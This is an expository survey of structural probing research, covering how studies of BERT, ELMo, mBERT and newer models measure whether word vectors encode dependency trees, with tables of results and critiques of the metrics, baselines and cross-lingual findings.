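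In "the black cat sleeps", the words "the", "black" and "sleeps" are each one link from "cat" and two links from each other. For the distances between vectors to match, "the" and "black" must lie on opposite sides of "cat", and so must "the" and "sleeps". That puts "black" and "sleeps" at the same point, when they should be at distance 2. Extra dimensions don't help, because each pair must still lie on a straight line through "cat", so only a tree without branches can fit exactly.

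With squared distances, the third neighbour only needs a third dimension. If "cat" is at (0,0,0), its three neighbours can go at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the squared distance between any two neighbours is 1 + 1 = 2.

The same construction works for any tree. The root is at the origin, and each dependent is one unit away from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all the other links. A path of m links is then m perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. An exact fit for a tree of n words takes n − 1 dimensions.

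Coenen and colleagues also proved that no power below 2 works for every tree. If the distance between vectors, raised to the power p, must equal the tree distance, then two neighbours of the same word, which are 2 apart in the tree, must have vectors 2^(1/p) apart. This is more than √2 when p is less than 2. But among k points at distance 1 from a centre, at least one pair is at most √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart. This limit approaches √2 as k grows, so if a word has enough neighbours, their vectors cannot all be as far apart as required. Powers above 2 can also represent any tree, but they knew of no simple way to describe the resulting shapes.

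Placing each dependent a random step away from its head also gives approximately the right distances, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If d is the number of dimensions and the steps are random Gaussian vectors with an average squared length of 1, the squared distance across m links has a mean of m and a standard deviation of m√(2/d). (The paper prints a different formula for the standard deviation, apparently by mistake.) For four links in 1,024 dimensions, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.18.

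This makes it more plausible that a network could arrive at such an arrangement, since placing a word requires only the position of its head. It doesn't show that BERT builds its vectors this way. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, object that the explanation leaves out the rest of BERT's architecture, including the attention mechanism, which has to use the vectors.

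BERT's trees also differ systematically from the ideal. Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the average squared length of each type of link. The ideal value is 1 for every type, but the averages ranged from about 1.2 for adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for fixed multi-word expressions and passive auxiliaries. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that ordinary dependency trees lack.

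The probe can still find a long link, because the minimum spanning tree depends on which distances are shorter than others. A link of 2.5 causes no error if the competing pairs are even further apart. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on BERT-base recovers multi-word expressions and passive auxiliaries especially well and adverbial clauses especially badly.

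Some later evidence suggests that these deviations can carry grammatical information. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* measured the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause in English questions. The tree distance between the two words was the same in every condition, but the probe's distance was shorter than the baseline when the clause had a tensed verb and longer when it had an infinitive. This happened in all 13 models, at most layers. The probe was trained only on tree distances, so it had no training signal for this contrast.

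### Scoring the trees

Hewitt and Manning scored the distances in two ways. The first score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the percentage of the true tree's links that appear in the predicted tree. It ignores punctuation as well as the direction and label of each link.

A probe that linked every word in "Maria praised Google because it hired her" to the next one would find four of the tree's six links, those between neighbouring words (Maria–praised, praised–Google, it–hired and hired–her). It would miss praised–hired and because–hired, so its UUAS would be 4/6, or 67%.

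The second score, DSpr., measures whether the distances are in the right order. For each word, the researchers compute the Spearman rank correlation between the true and predicted distances to the words in the sentence. They average the results over sentences of the same length, then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. In the example's tree, "hired" is closer to "praised" than "because" is, but in the chain it is further away. The correlation for the distances from "praised" to the six other words is only about 0.50.

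UUAS depends on finding the nearest words, while DSpr. also reflects distances between words in different parts of the sentence. For depth, Hewitt and Manning report a similar rank correlation and how often the probe identifies the root.

### Results on the Penn Treebank

The test sentences come from *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank, with trees in the Stanford Dependencies format, a predecessor of Universal Dependencies. Hewitt and Manning compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines. The first links each word to the next. The second applies the probe to ELMo's word vectors, which contain no information about context or word order. The third gives each word a weighted average of all the word vectors in the sentence, with the weight halving for each word of distance. The fourth passes the word vectors through a randomly initialised LSTM, which has the capacity of ELMo's first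 layer without its training.

| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr. | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
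| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The low score for ELMo's word vectors shows that the probe can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors. The large classifiers that Hewitt and Liang criticised could memorise labels for individual words, but a word's identity is little help in predicting which word it attaches to in a new sentence. Word vectors are more useful for finding the root, probably because the root is usually a verb.

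The random LSTM is the most informative baseline. It beats the chain by 11 points, but its trees are mostly the chain with simple changes. Training ELMo adds another 17 points. BERT does better still, although Hewitt and Manning developed their method on LSTMs and applied it to BERT without changes. As in the edge-probing study, there is no random version of BERT for comparison.

The vectors encode syntax trees only approximately, though Hewitt and Manning call these results evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded" in them. At a UUAS of 82.5, the probe misses an average of three or four links in a tree with 20. The correlation of 0.86 suggests that the overall arrangement is usually about right even when some links are wrong.

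The probe works best on layers a little above the middle. Layer 7 is best in BERT-base. In BERT-large, layer 15 has the highest UUAS and layer 16 the highest DSpr. Liu and colleagues' probes did quite a different task, labelling syntactic dependencies, and worked best at almost the same layers. This agreement is good evidence that syntax is easiest to extract around these layers.

The method also works on newer models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B as well as BERT-large. The probes recovered links far more accurately than the models' raw distances did, though they were biased towards linking words that are close together in the sentence.

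### How many dimensions a tree needs

In the main experiments, B was a square matrix, so it could use every dimension of the vectors. Hewitt and Manning then limited B to k rows, so that it mapped each vector to only k numbers. Accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, although the original vectors have 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large. With k = 64, a probe on BERT-large has about 65,000 parameters instead of over a million.

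The result fits the idea that syntax occupies a small part of the vector space and leaves the rest for other information. Coenen and colleagues found some support for this idea. They trained a second matrix in a similar way to separate the different meanings of a word, and it seemed to use directions largely perpendicular to those of the structural probe.

Hewitt and Manning found it curious that ELMo and both BERT models needed about the same number of dimensions. The trees themselves may be part of the reason. Fitting a 30-word sentence's tree exactly takes 29 dimensions, whatever the model, and 64 dimensions are enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words. The plateau may therefore reflect the length of newspaper sentences as much as how ELMo and BERT store syntax.

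### What distances add to label prediction

The probe has to use the same matrix B for every sentence. The construction above gives an arrangement of points for any tree, but the probe can't fit a new arrangement to each sentence. After training, the language model's vectors and B determine the positions of the words, and those positions have to form the right tree even for sentences the probe wasn't trained on.

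The distances within a sentence also constrain each other. An edge probe's prediction for one pair of words can change without affecting its predictions for other pairs. If B moved "hired" closer to "praised", it would change the distance from "hired" to every other word in the sentence. A good score therefore supports a claim about how the vectors are organised, which is more specific than the claim that a classifier can extract syntactic labels from them.

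The paper's reviewers pointed out that one could instead train a probe to find each word's head, as many parsers do. Hewitt and Manning agreed that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately than their probe, but they wanted to test the strict hypothesis that the distances between all pairs of words follow the tree. They also argued that distances depend less on disputed conventions, such as whether a preposition or its noun is the head of a phrase. This argument is more convincing for DSpr. than for UUAS, which counts a link as wrong even if it follows an equally defensible convention.

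This strictness limits what the structural probe can detect. It doesn't identify whether a link joins a subject or an object to its verb, which edge probes can predict. A low score may mean only that the vectors store the tree in some other form.

### A non-linear version

White and colleagues saw no reason why BERT should store syntax in a form suited to linear probes. They replaced the distance with one based on a radial-basis function (RBF), which keeps the matrix B but adds a curve:

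d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

The setting σ controls how quickly the curve flattens. The new probe has the same number of parameters as the linear one, so any improvement can't come from a larger network.

White and colleagues compared the probes on the last layer of mBERT, using Universal Dependencies trees for six languages. The RBF probe improved UUAS significantly in all six, by 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. In English, UUAS rose from 58.0 to 62.8. (These scores are much lower than those on the Penn Treebank, but the model and layer are also different.) Another non-linear distance improved UUAS only in English and Tamil, and a third lowered it in every language.

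The results were less favourable for DSpr., which the RBF probe raised in Basque, Tamil and Turkish but lowered in English, Finnish and Korean, compared with the linear probe. The squared RBF distance can't exceed 2, so it can't match the distances between words that are many links apart in the tree. These pairs soon stop influencing B, and training then mainly fits the distances between words that are close together in the tree, which are the ones that matter for UUAS.

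White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT stores at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly doesn't follow from their experiment, because the RBF distance always increases with the linear distance. With the same B, both probes rank all pairs of words in the same order, so they produce the same minimum spanning tree, UUAS and DSpr. The improvement must come from training, which finds a better B for UUAS when distant pairs count for less. A linear probe using that B would score just as well. The experiment therefore shows only that Hewitt and Manning's loss doesn't find the best linear map for recovering links.

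White and colleagues also offer a speculative explanation based on attention. If the transformed vectors had length 1, the exponential in the RBF formula would resemble the one BERT uses to compute attention weights. BERT could then use the tree to attend to syntactically close words. The resemblance is only rough because BERT applies two different transformations to the words it compares, while the probe applies one.

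### Small phrases before the overall structure

*Derivational Probing* combines the structural probe with the expected layer from the pipeline paper to examine how a tree develops across layers, which the best layer for the whole tree doesn't show. For each layer ℓ, it trains a mixture of layers 0 to ℓ together with a matrix B, recovers the full tree, and calculates UUAS separately for different parts of the tree. These scores give each part its own expected layer.

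They distinguish the overall structure (the main verb's links to its direct dependents) from the links inside smaller phrases. In their example "The concert caused a major stir", the overall structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir". "The" links to "concert" inside the subject phrase, and "a" and "major" link to "stir" inside the object phrase. BERT might complete the small phrases first (bottom-up), start with the overall structure (top-down), or develop both at once (in parallel).

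The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 of them for training. An automatic parser supplied the trees. The sentences fell into four groups, based on whether the main verb had an object, a prepositional phrase, both, or a noun phrase after a verb like "were". In all four groups, the overall structure had a higher expected layer than any of the smaller phrases, in both BERT-base and BERT-large. The researchers conclude that BERT builds trees from the bottom up.

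This comparison avoids some weaknesses of the original pipeline claim. The parts of the tree come from the same sentences and the same probe, so differences between datasets or tasks can't explain the order. The results also held across five random seeds.

However, a larger share of easy examples still lowers the expected layer, which is the problem Niu and colleagues identified. Links inside small phrases often join adjacent words, such as "the" and "concert", whereas "caused" and "stir" are three words apart. The order may therefore be from short links to long ones, and a fairer test would compare links that span the same number of words. Either way, the result fits the rough progression from local to wide context found with other probes.

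The order doesn't seem to be universal, either. In two sizes of GPT-2, the overall structure and the smaller phrases had similar expected layers, which suggests that they develop in parallel. The comparison with BERT is difficult because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for a subject can't depend on the verb after it.

The researchers also examined whether the timing affects BERT's behaviour. They compared sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with versions containing the ungrammatical "avoids". They estimated each sentence's probability by masking one token at a time and combining BERT's predictions. BERT-base gave the grammatical version a higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large did so in 983.

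The overall structure tended to form earlier in BERT-base's failures than in its successes, but later in BERT-large's failures. The researchers propose that there is an optimal range of layers for forming this structure, and that forming it too early or too late leads to errors. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the timing difference is opposite in the two models. Even a reliable difference would only be a correlation, since the researchers didn't change the timing to see whether the errors changed.

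## What structural probes respond to besides syntax

A structural probe on BERT-large recovers 82.5% of the syntactic links between words in newspaper sentences, but it can find a link for reasons that have little to do with grammar. About half of all links join neighbouring words, so word position alone can suggest them. Meaning helps with many others, since "ate" and "pizza" are probably linked in any sentence that contains both. The score also depends on how researchers train the probe and which syntactic trees they use. Several studies varied these factors one at a time, which gives some idea of how much of the score reflects syntax.

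### The same matrix, trained as a parser

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether probing needs its own kind of model at all. They compared the structural probe with a simple parser that also consists of a single matrix B and computes distances in the same way. Only the training differs. The structural probe's loss grows with every distance that departs from the tree distance, while the parser's loss compares two totals:

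loss = (sum of predicted distances over the true tree's links) − (sum over the minimum spanning tree's links)

The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the true tree's total is as small as the minimum spanning tree's.

In the earlier example of "the cat sleeps", predicted squared distances of 1.3 between "the" and "cat", 0.8 between "cat" and "sleeps", and 1.9 between "the" and "sleeps" gave the structural probe a loss of about 0.13. The parser's loss would be zero, because the minimum spanning tree is already correct. If the predicted squared distance between "the" and "sleeps" fell to 1.0, the minimum spanning tree would link those two words instead of "the" and "cat". Its total would be 1.8, compared with 2.1 for the true tree, and the parser's loss would be the difference, 0.3.

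Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of mBERT, using Universal Dependencies trees for nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr., the rank correlation of distances, in all nine. The parser only has to place linked words closer together than the alternatives, and its loss doesn't set the distance between words that are five links apart. When the researchers measured distances within the predicted trees instead, the average difference in DSpr. shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

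"A Tale of a Probe and a Parser" tentatively recommends UUAS, because parsing researchers know it well and nobody has given a good reason to prefer DSpr. But the choice depends on the question. DSpr more directly measures whether all the distances in a sentence follow the tree, which is what Hewitt and Manning wanted to test. UUAS is more useful for finding out how many links a linear map can recover, and the parser is the better probe for that purpose.

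Hall Maudslay and colleagues gained the 11 points in English by changing only the training, with the same vectors and the same kind of matrix. A gap of that size between two published scores may therefore be unrelated to differences between the language models. The result also supports the earlier explanation of why White and colleagues' non-linear probe improved UUAS. Their curved distance added 4.8 points in English on the same layer of mBERT, less than the change in training did.

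### Sentences with invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) argued in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that earlier studies had never separated syntax from meaning. They argued that a probe for syntax should work on sentences that are grammatical but make no sense, such as Noam Chomsky's "colourless green ideas sleep furiously". They modelled their test sentences on Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which consists largely of invented words.

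The researchers took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pronounceable non-words wherever they had one in the right grammatical form. For example, they replaced a plural noun with an invented plural. They kept words like "the" and "of" and left each sentence's syntax tree unchanged. They trained their probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on both the original and the altered test sentences.

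When the probe was the parser from the earlier study, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline of fixed word vectors with position information.

The researchers scored the structural probe only on DSpr. and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words. For each sentence length, this baseline always predicts the same tree, built from the most common links in training sentences of that length. BERT's lead over the baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below a tree that links each word to the next (0.584). The relative losses are large, but the leads were small to begin with because a tree that ignores the words already gets much of the order of distances right.

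Such a crude baseline does well partly because a sentence has relatively few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. A sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻², which is only 125 for five words, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and 36 possible labels raises that number to just over a billion.

The drop in scores is good evidence that the probes use the words' meanings or identities. But Hall Maudslay and Cotterell seem too strict when they write that a probe that really extracts syntax should do just as well on the invented sentences. In "she ate the pizza with a fork", "with a fork" describes the eating, while in "she ate the pizza with olives", "with olives" describes the pizza. If invented words replaced "ate", "pizza" and "fork", no reader could tell which was meant, yet only the original tree would count as correct. An invented verb also doesn't show whether it takes an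 object, which is arguably a matter of grammar.

BERT splits words into pieces, which may have lowered the scores further because the researchers used only the vector of each word's first piece. The "-s" of an invented plural may well be in a later piece. Attention can carry that information back to the first piece, but BERT has had little training on such fragments.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about BERT's knowledge of syntax, because the probes may be at fault. They say a fair test would also train the probes on invented sentences, which would require more non-words than they had.

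### Two ways to draw the tree

Hewitt and Manning hoped that using distances would make their results less dependent on disputed annotation rules. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* They trained structural probes on two sets of trees for the same sentences in 13 languages. One set followed UD, which links content words directly to each other, and the other followed Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which often makes function words the heads.

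In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" to it, with "from" as a marker on "room". SUD makes "has" the root, and attaches "from" to "chased" and "room" to "from". The researchers combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees, and measured the share of words assigned the correct head.

On mBERT, the UD probes were 3 points better than the SUD probes at layer 7 and 4 points better with a weighted average of all the layers. The gap was more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese. The SUD probes did somewhat better on Basque, and neither did clearly better on Finnish, Korean or Turkish. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, barely changed the gap.

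The shape of the trees explains much of UD's advantage. SUD trees are taller because they have extra function words on the path from the root. Their height, measured as the longest path from the root to any word, averages 5.91 links, compared with 4.20 in UD. The difference is large in Japanese (8.18 against 4.40) but small in Korean (4.07 against 3.86). Across the 13 languages, the increase in height correlated with UD's advantage at 0.82. UD's links are slightly longer on average (3.14 words against 3.00), so its advantage can't come from linking words that are closer together.

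Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the syntax in BERT and ELMo fits UD better than SUD in most languages. But structural probes may instead have trouble with tall trees, regardless of what the vectors contain. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT as a full parser, it attached 89.9% of words correctly with UD and 89.6% with SUD, so SUD trees aren't harder to learn in general. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, though, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a gap of 10 points in two languages shows that attachment scores depend heavily on the annotation rules.

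### Distance, depth and interfering nouns

Ordinary text mixes long-distance links between words, deeply nested clauses and rare words, which makes it hard to tell what causes a probe's errors. Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences, varying these properties separately. They trained probes on the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of BERT-large and two newer models, and checked whether the probes linked each verb to its subject.

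| Construction | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | distance |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | distance, number of interfering nouns |
| Clauses inside clauses | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | depth and distance |
| Clauses at the end | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | depth, at constant distance |

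Distance between subject and verb had the largest effect. Adverbs that put the verb three words from its subject lowered accuracy by about 40 points, even with no competing noun in the sentence. The polar probe, a later variant that also predicts labels and directions, lost accuracy more slowly as distance grew.

When a sentence contained even a single prepositional phrase, the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. In "the mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both nouns. A tree can't contain a loop, so these two links rule out the correct link between "mouse" and "cat". The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large. The researchers attribute this to the model's attention running in both directions.

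The probe made more of these errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural than when only the subject matched the verb in number. This suggests that the probe's distances reflect agreement as well as nearness. Ungrammatical verb forms also increased the errors, much as they do in people, though people have no trouble with a sentence as simple as "the keys to the cabinet are big".

Depth also affects accuracy, but less. When clauses follow one another at the end of the sentence, each subject stays at the same distance from its verb, yet accuracy falls for deeper clauses and recovers only partly for the last one. When clauses are nested inside each other, the deepest subject and verb are the closest together ("the fox protects"), and the probe finds that link most often. The raw vectors find it just as often without a trained matrix. In ordinary text, the probe's advantage over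 the raw vectors also disappears for words ten links below the root.

How predictable a word is from the preceding text made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. The Jabberwocky results may not contradict this, because a word can be unexpected in its context and still be familiar to BERT. "Ideas" is a surprising subject for "sleep", but both words appear in thousands of other sentences in BERT's training data. Probes might therefore do well on Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" even if they do badly on sentences with invented words like Carroll's.

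On ordinary text overall, the probes still did far better than a baseline that uses only word order. Their preference for nearby words may come partly from the probes' training data, in which most links are very short. If so, training the probes differently could reduce it without changing the language model. But the researchers also think the models may represent distant links less faithfully, or in a form that a linear probe distorts.

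### Some relations are much easier than others

The controlled sentences test little besides subjects and verbs. Vigneaux and colleagues broke down the probe's UUAS on ordinary newspaper text by relation type. Their measure, the undirected attachment score by label (UASL), is the share of links of one type that the probe recovers. The probe doesn't predict the label, so UASL shows only how easily it links the two words.

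| Relation | Example | Training links | 90% of links span at most | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "praised" in "she was praised" | 7,448 | 2 words | among the highest |
| Expletive | "there" and "is" in "there is a problem" | 855 | 4 words | among the highest |
| Adverbial clause | "left" and "rained" in "we left because it rained" | 6,210 | 17 words | among the lowest |
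| Parataxis | "learned" and "check" in "I learned my lesson: check the oven" | 1,643 | 17 words | among the lowest |

How often a relation occurs doesn't explain the difference. Adverbial clauses are nearly as common as passive auxiliaries, and parataxis (two clauses side by side, without a conjunction) is about twice as common as expletives. Vigneaux and colleagues found that they could predict most of the variation in BERT-base from the distance between the linked words and the diversity of the heads. Across 42 relations, the best fit was

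UASL = 1.045 − 0.252 D + 0.163 S − 0.082 H

D is the average logarithm of the distance, S is the standard deviation of that logarithm, and H is the diversity of the heads, in bits. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation between relations.

If the logarithms are natural, as they are in the curves the researchers fit for single relations, doubling every distance lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 points. S has a positive sign because, when two relations have the same average distance, the one with more varied distances tends to include more short links, which are easy to recover.

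The diversity measure is a form of entropy that treats similar words as partly the same word:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ [Σᵧ Z(x,y) p(y)]

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x,y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1, based on fastText vectors. For example, if a relation had eight equally common heads and every pair of different heads had a similarity of 0, H would be 3 bits. If the similarity were 0.5 instead, H would be about 0.83 bits. Each additional bit lowers the predicted accuracy by about 8 points. Using BERT's own vectors to measure similarity gave almost the same result. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

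Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that BERT's ability to identify a relation depends on the particular words involved and not on abstract syntactic properties. The finding suggests a limit to abstraction, because a fully abstract relation should be equally easy to find with any head. But their conclusion goes too far, because relations with diverse heads may be difficult for other reasons, such as having more plausible heads to choose from. A passive auxiliary nearly always belongs to the participle just after it, whereas an adverbial clause in a long sentence could modify any of several verbs. The formula doesn't include the number of plausible heads, so the effect attributed to diversity may come from that number instead.

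Distance doesn't affect the probe's accuracy equally for all relations. In "I think he needs cookies", "needs" is the verb of a clause that completes the meaning of "think". Links of this type span the widest range of distances in the data, yet the probe's accuracy hardly falls as they get longer. Perhaps verbs like "think" predict a clause so strongly that the probe can find the clause's verb even when it is far away.

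All three predictors had the same signs in DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J as in BERT-base, although the effect of S wasn't statistically significant in ModernBERT. The formula explained between 61% and 75% of the variation in these models. The probe was most accurate on BERT-base, with a UUAS of 81.5, compared with 78.3 on GPT-J, even though GPT-J is much larger, with six billion parameters.

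As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. UUAS was only 9.3, the effect of distance disappeared, and the three predictors explained 20% of the variation. Passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions dropped from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. They conclude that the pattern in the other models doesn't come from the treebank or the scoring method, and that information about which words occur together can't produce it.

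The control is weaker than it looks, because 9.3 is about what guessing would achieve. A random tree over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 9.5% for a 21-word sentence. By comparison, ELMo's context-free word vectors scored 26.8 in Hewitt and Manning's experiments. The shuffled model scored no higher than 9.3 even at layer 0, where it has vectors for word pieces and positions. We can't learn what makes links easy or hard to recover from a probe that recovers almost nothing, so the control is little help in judging how well a working probe could do with word co-occurrence alone.

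### How much of a UUAS score is syntax?

Hewitt and Manning's baselines help estimate roughly how much of BERT-large's score is evidence of syntax. Linking each word to the next scores 48.9, an untrained LSTM scores 59.8, and BERT-large scores 82.5. The 22.7 points between the last two require a trained model, but some of them may depend on familiar words. The Jabberwocky test removes most of the help from familiar words, and BERT-large still leads its baseline by 20.4 points. The 22.7 and 20.4 points come from different treebanks and differently trained probes, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Still, they suggest that about 20 points, or a quarter of BERT-large's score, are evidence of syntax and can't be explained by nearness or familiar words.

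This is an estimate of how much syntax the score can prove, and BERT may represent more. A probe gets no credit here for linking "the" to "dog", because the chain of neighbours includes the same link, but BERT may still represent it as a grammatical relation. The probe is also penalised for some unavoidable mistakes on the invented sentences.

Sentences that hold word distance constant provide more direct evidence. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compared clauses with and without a tensed verb. In "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", the embedded subject and verb are adjacent, so word distance can't explain why the probe places them closer together in the second. But the different word forms could also explain this, so a further test left the text unchanged and swapped only the model's internal vector for the main verb, such as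 "see" or "think". In eight of the 13 models, this moved the embedded subject's distances from "what" and from its own verb in opposite directions, as the paper's theory predicted. Clause type seems to affect the probe's distances in these models, but only modestly, since the differences in the original comparison were about 5 to 20% of the distance.

Comparisons between languages need particular care. In the treebanks that Kulmizev and colleagues used, the average UD link spans 2.49 words in Japanese and 4.17 in Arabic, and Arabic trees are much taller. A probe that favours short links and shallow trees would probably score higher in Japanese than in Arabic even if mBERT represented both grammars equally well.

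## One syntactic subspace for many languages

Two studies from 2019 found that mBERT can often learn a task from labeled examples in one language and then do it in another, which suggested that the model hadn't developed a separate grammar for each language. It could have done so, since its training text in 104 languages had no translations or language labels, and separate grammars would also have kept the languages from interfering with each other.

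### Labels in one language, tests in another

In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech in one language and tested it on others without further training. Accuracy was above 80% in every direction between English, German, Spanish and Italian. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, the model tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, even though the fine-tuning data contained no labelled words in Hindi's script. Accuracy from English to Japanese was only 49%.

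Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was the problem, and grouped the languages by whether the verb usually comes before the object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on verb-before-object languages | Tested on verb-after-object languages |
|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| Verb after object | 64.0 | 64.2 |

The first row supports them, but the second doesn't, since models fine-tuned on verb-final languages did no better on other verb-final languages. The results for adjective-noun order are also mixed. On languages that put the adjective first, models fine-tuned on languages with the opposite order did slightly better (75.1) than those fine-tuned on languages with the same order (73.3). Word order probably matters, but the verb-final group contains Basque, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Turkish, which have little else in common.

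Transfer works for whole dependency trees too. In *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, Wu and Dredze (2019) fine-tuned mBERT as a parser on English and tested it on 31 languages, including English. On average, the parser attached 71.4% of words to the correct head, compared with 91.3% when they fine-tuned mBERT on each language separately. Excluding English, scores ranged from 84.6% in Italian to 36.6% in Japanese.

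The same study found that mBERT's vectors also encode the language of the text. A linear classifier on the frozen vectors identified which of 99 languages a text was in with about 96% accuracy at every layer tested. Another experiment by Pires and colleagues suggests how this information can coexist with shared grammar. They took 5,000 English sentences with German translations, averaged the word vectors in each sentence, and calculated the average difference between the English and German sentence vectors. When they added this difference to each English sentence's vector, the nearest German vector was that of the correct translation more than half the time at all but the lowest layers.

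A language thus seems to shift all its vectors by roughly the same amount. A structural probe can't detect this shift, because moving every word's vector in a sentence by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them. The vectors can therefore clearly reveal the language and still have the same syntactic distances as those of another language.

### English with no familiar characters

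Shared word pieces could explain transfer. Numbers, web addresses and many names look the same in several languages, and Pires and colleagues proposed that these pieces lead the model to represent the words around them in a common space. Wu and Dredze found that transfer from English was better for languages that shared more word pieces with it, with a correlation above 0.5 in four of their five tasks. But related languages usually share grammar as well as vocabulary, so the correlation can't show whether shared vocabulary or shared grammar helps.

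In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of shared characters by inventing a language. They added a large constant to the code number of every character in the English Wikipedia. The resulting "Fake-English" has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any real language. They trained small multilingual models on pairs of languages, fine-tuned each model on English or Fake-English, and tested it on the other language in the pair. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

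| Tested on | From English | From Fake-English | From Fake-English, word order scrambled in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 | 43.1 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 | 53.6 |

Removing every shared word piece lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. In a second task, finding names, Fake-English did about as well as English for Spanish and Hindi but three points worse for Russian. Shared vocabulary is not necessary, at least for these language pairs.

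The last column is harder to interpret. K and colleagues scrambled the words of both languages during the original training and concluded that similar word order is important for transfer. But scrambling also prevents the model from learning either language's word order, and the fine-tuning and test sentences were in normal order. Some of the loss may therefore come from the model being worse at language. A fairer test would give the two languages different but regular word orders.

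These experiments show that something carries over between languages, but they test sentence meaning and names, which reveal little about syntax. Fine-tuning also changes the vectors, so the experiments can't show whether the original mBERT stored the grammar of several languages in the same directions.

### A structural probe for each language

Chi and colleagues kept mBERT frozen and trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on Universal Dependencies trees. They used eleven languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. (One passage of the paper says ten. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog speaks of ten languages besides English, which probably explains the difference.)

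They first tested whether mBERT encodes trees in each language, comparing it with two baselines. One was a chain linking each word to the next. The other, which Hewitt and Manning did not have for BERT, was an mBERT with random weights in all its attention layers but trained word-piece and position vectors. This second baseline scored 52.9 on average, against 47.9 for the chain, so randomly mixing trained word vectors accounts for a fair amount of a probe's score.

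The probes on the trained model averaged 76.8 UUAS. They beat the stronger of the two baselines for each language by an average of 22.0 points, ranging from 15.7 in Arabic to 28.1 in German. The random model has the same design and word vectors as the trained one, so this gain must come from what the layers above those vectors learned in training.

The probes worked best at layer 7 or 8 in every language, much as in English BERT-base, even though de Vries and colleagues found that mixing weights peak earlier in mBERT than in a Dutch model. Giving the probe more than about 64 or 128 dimensions didn't help, as in English, and here too sentence length may set the limit.

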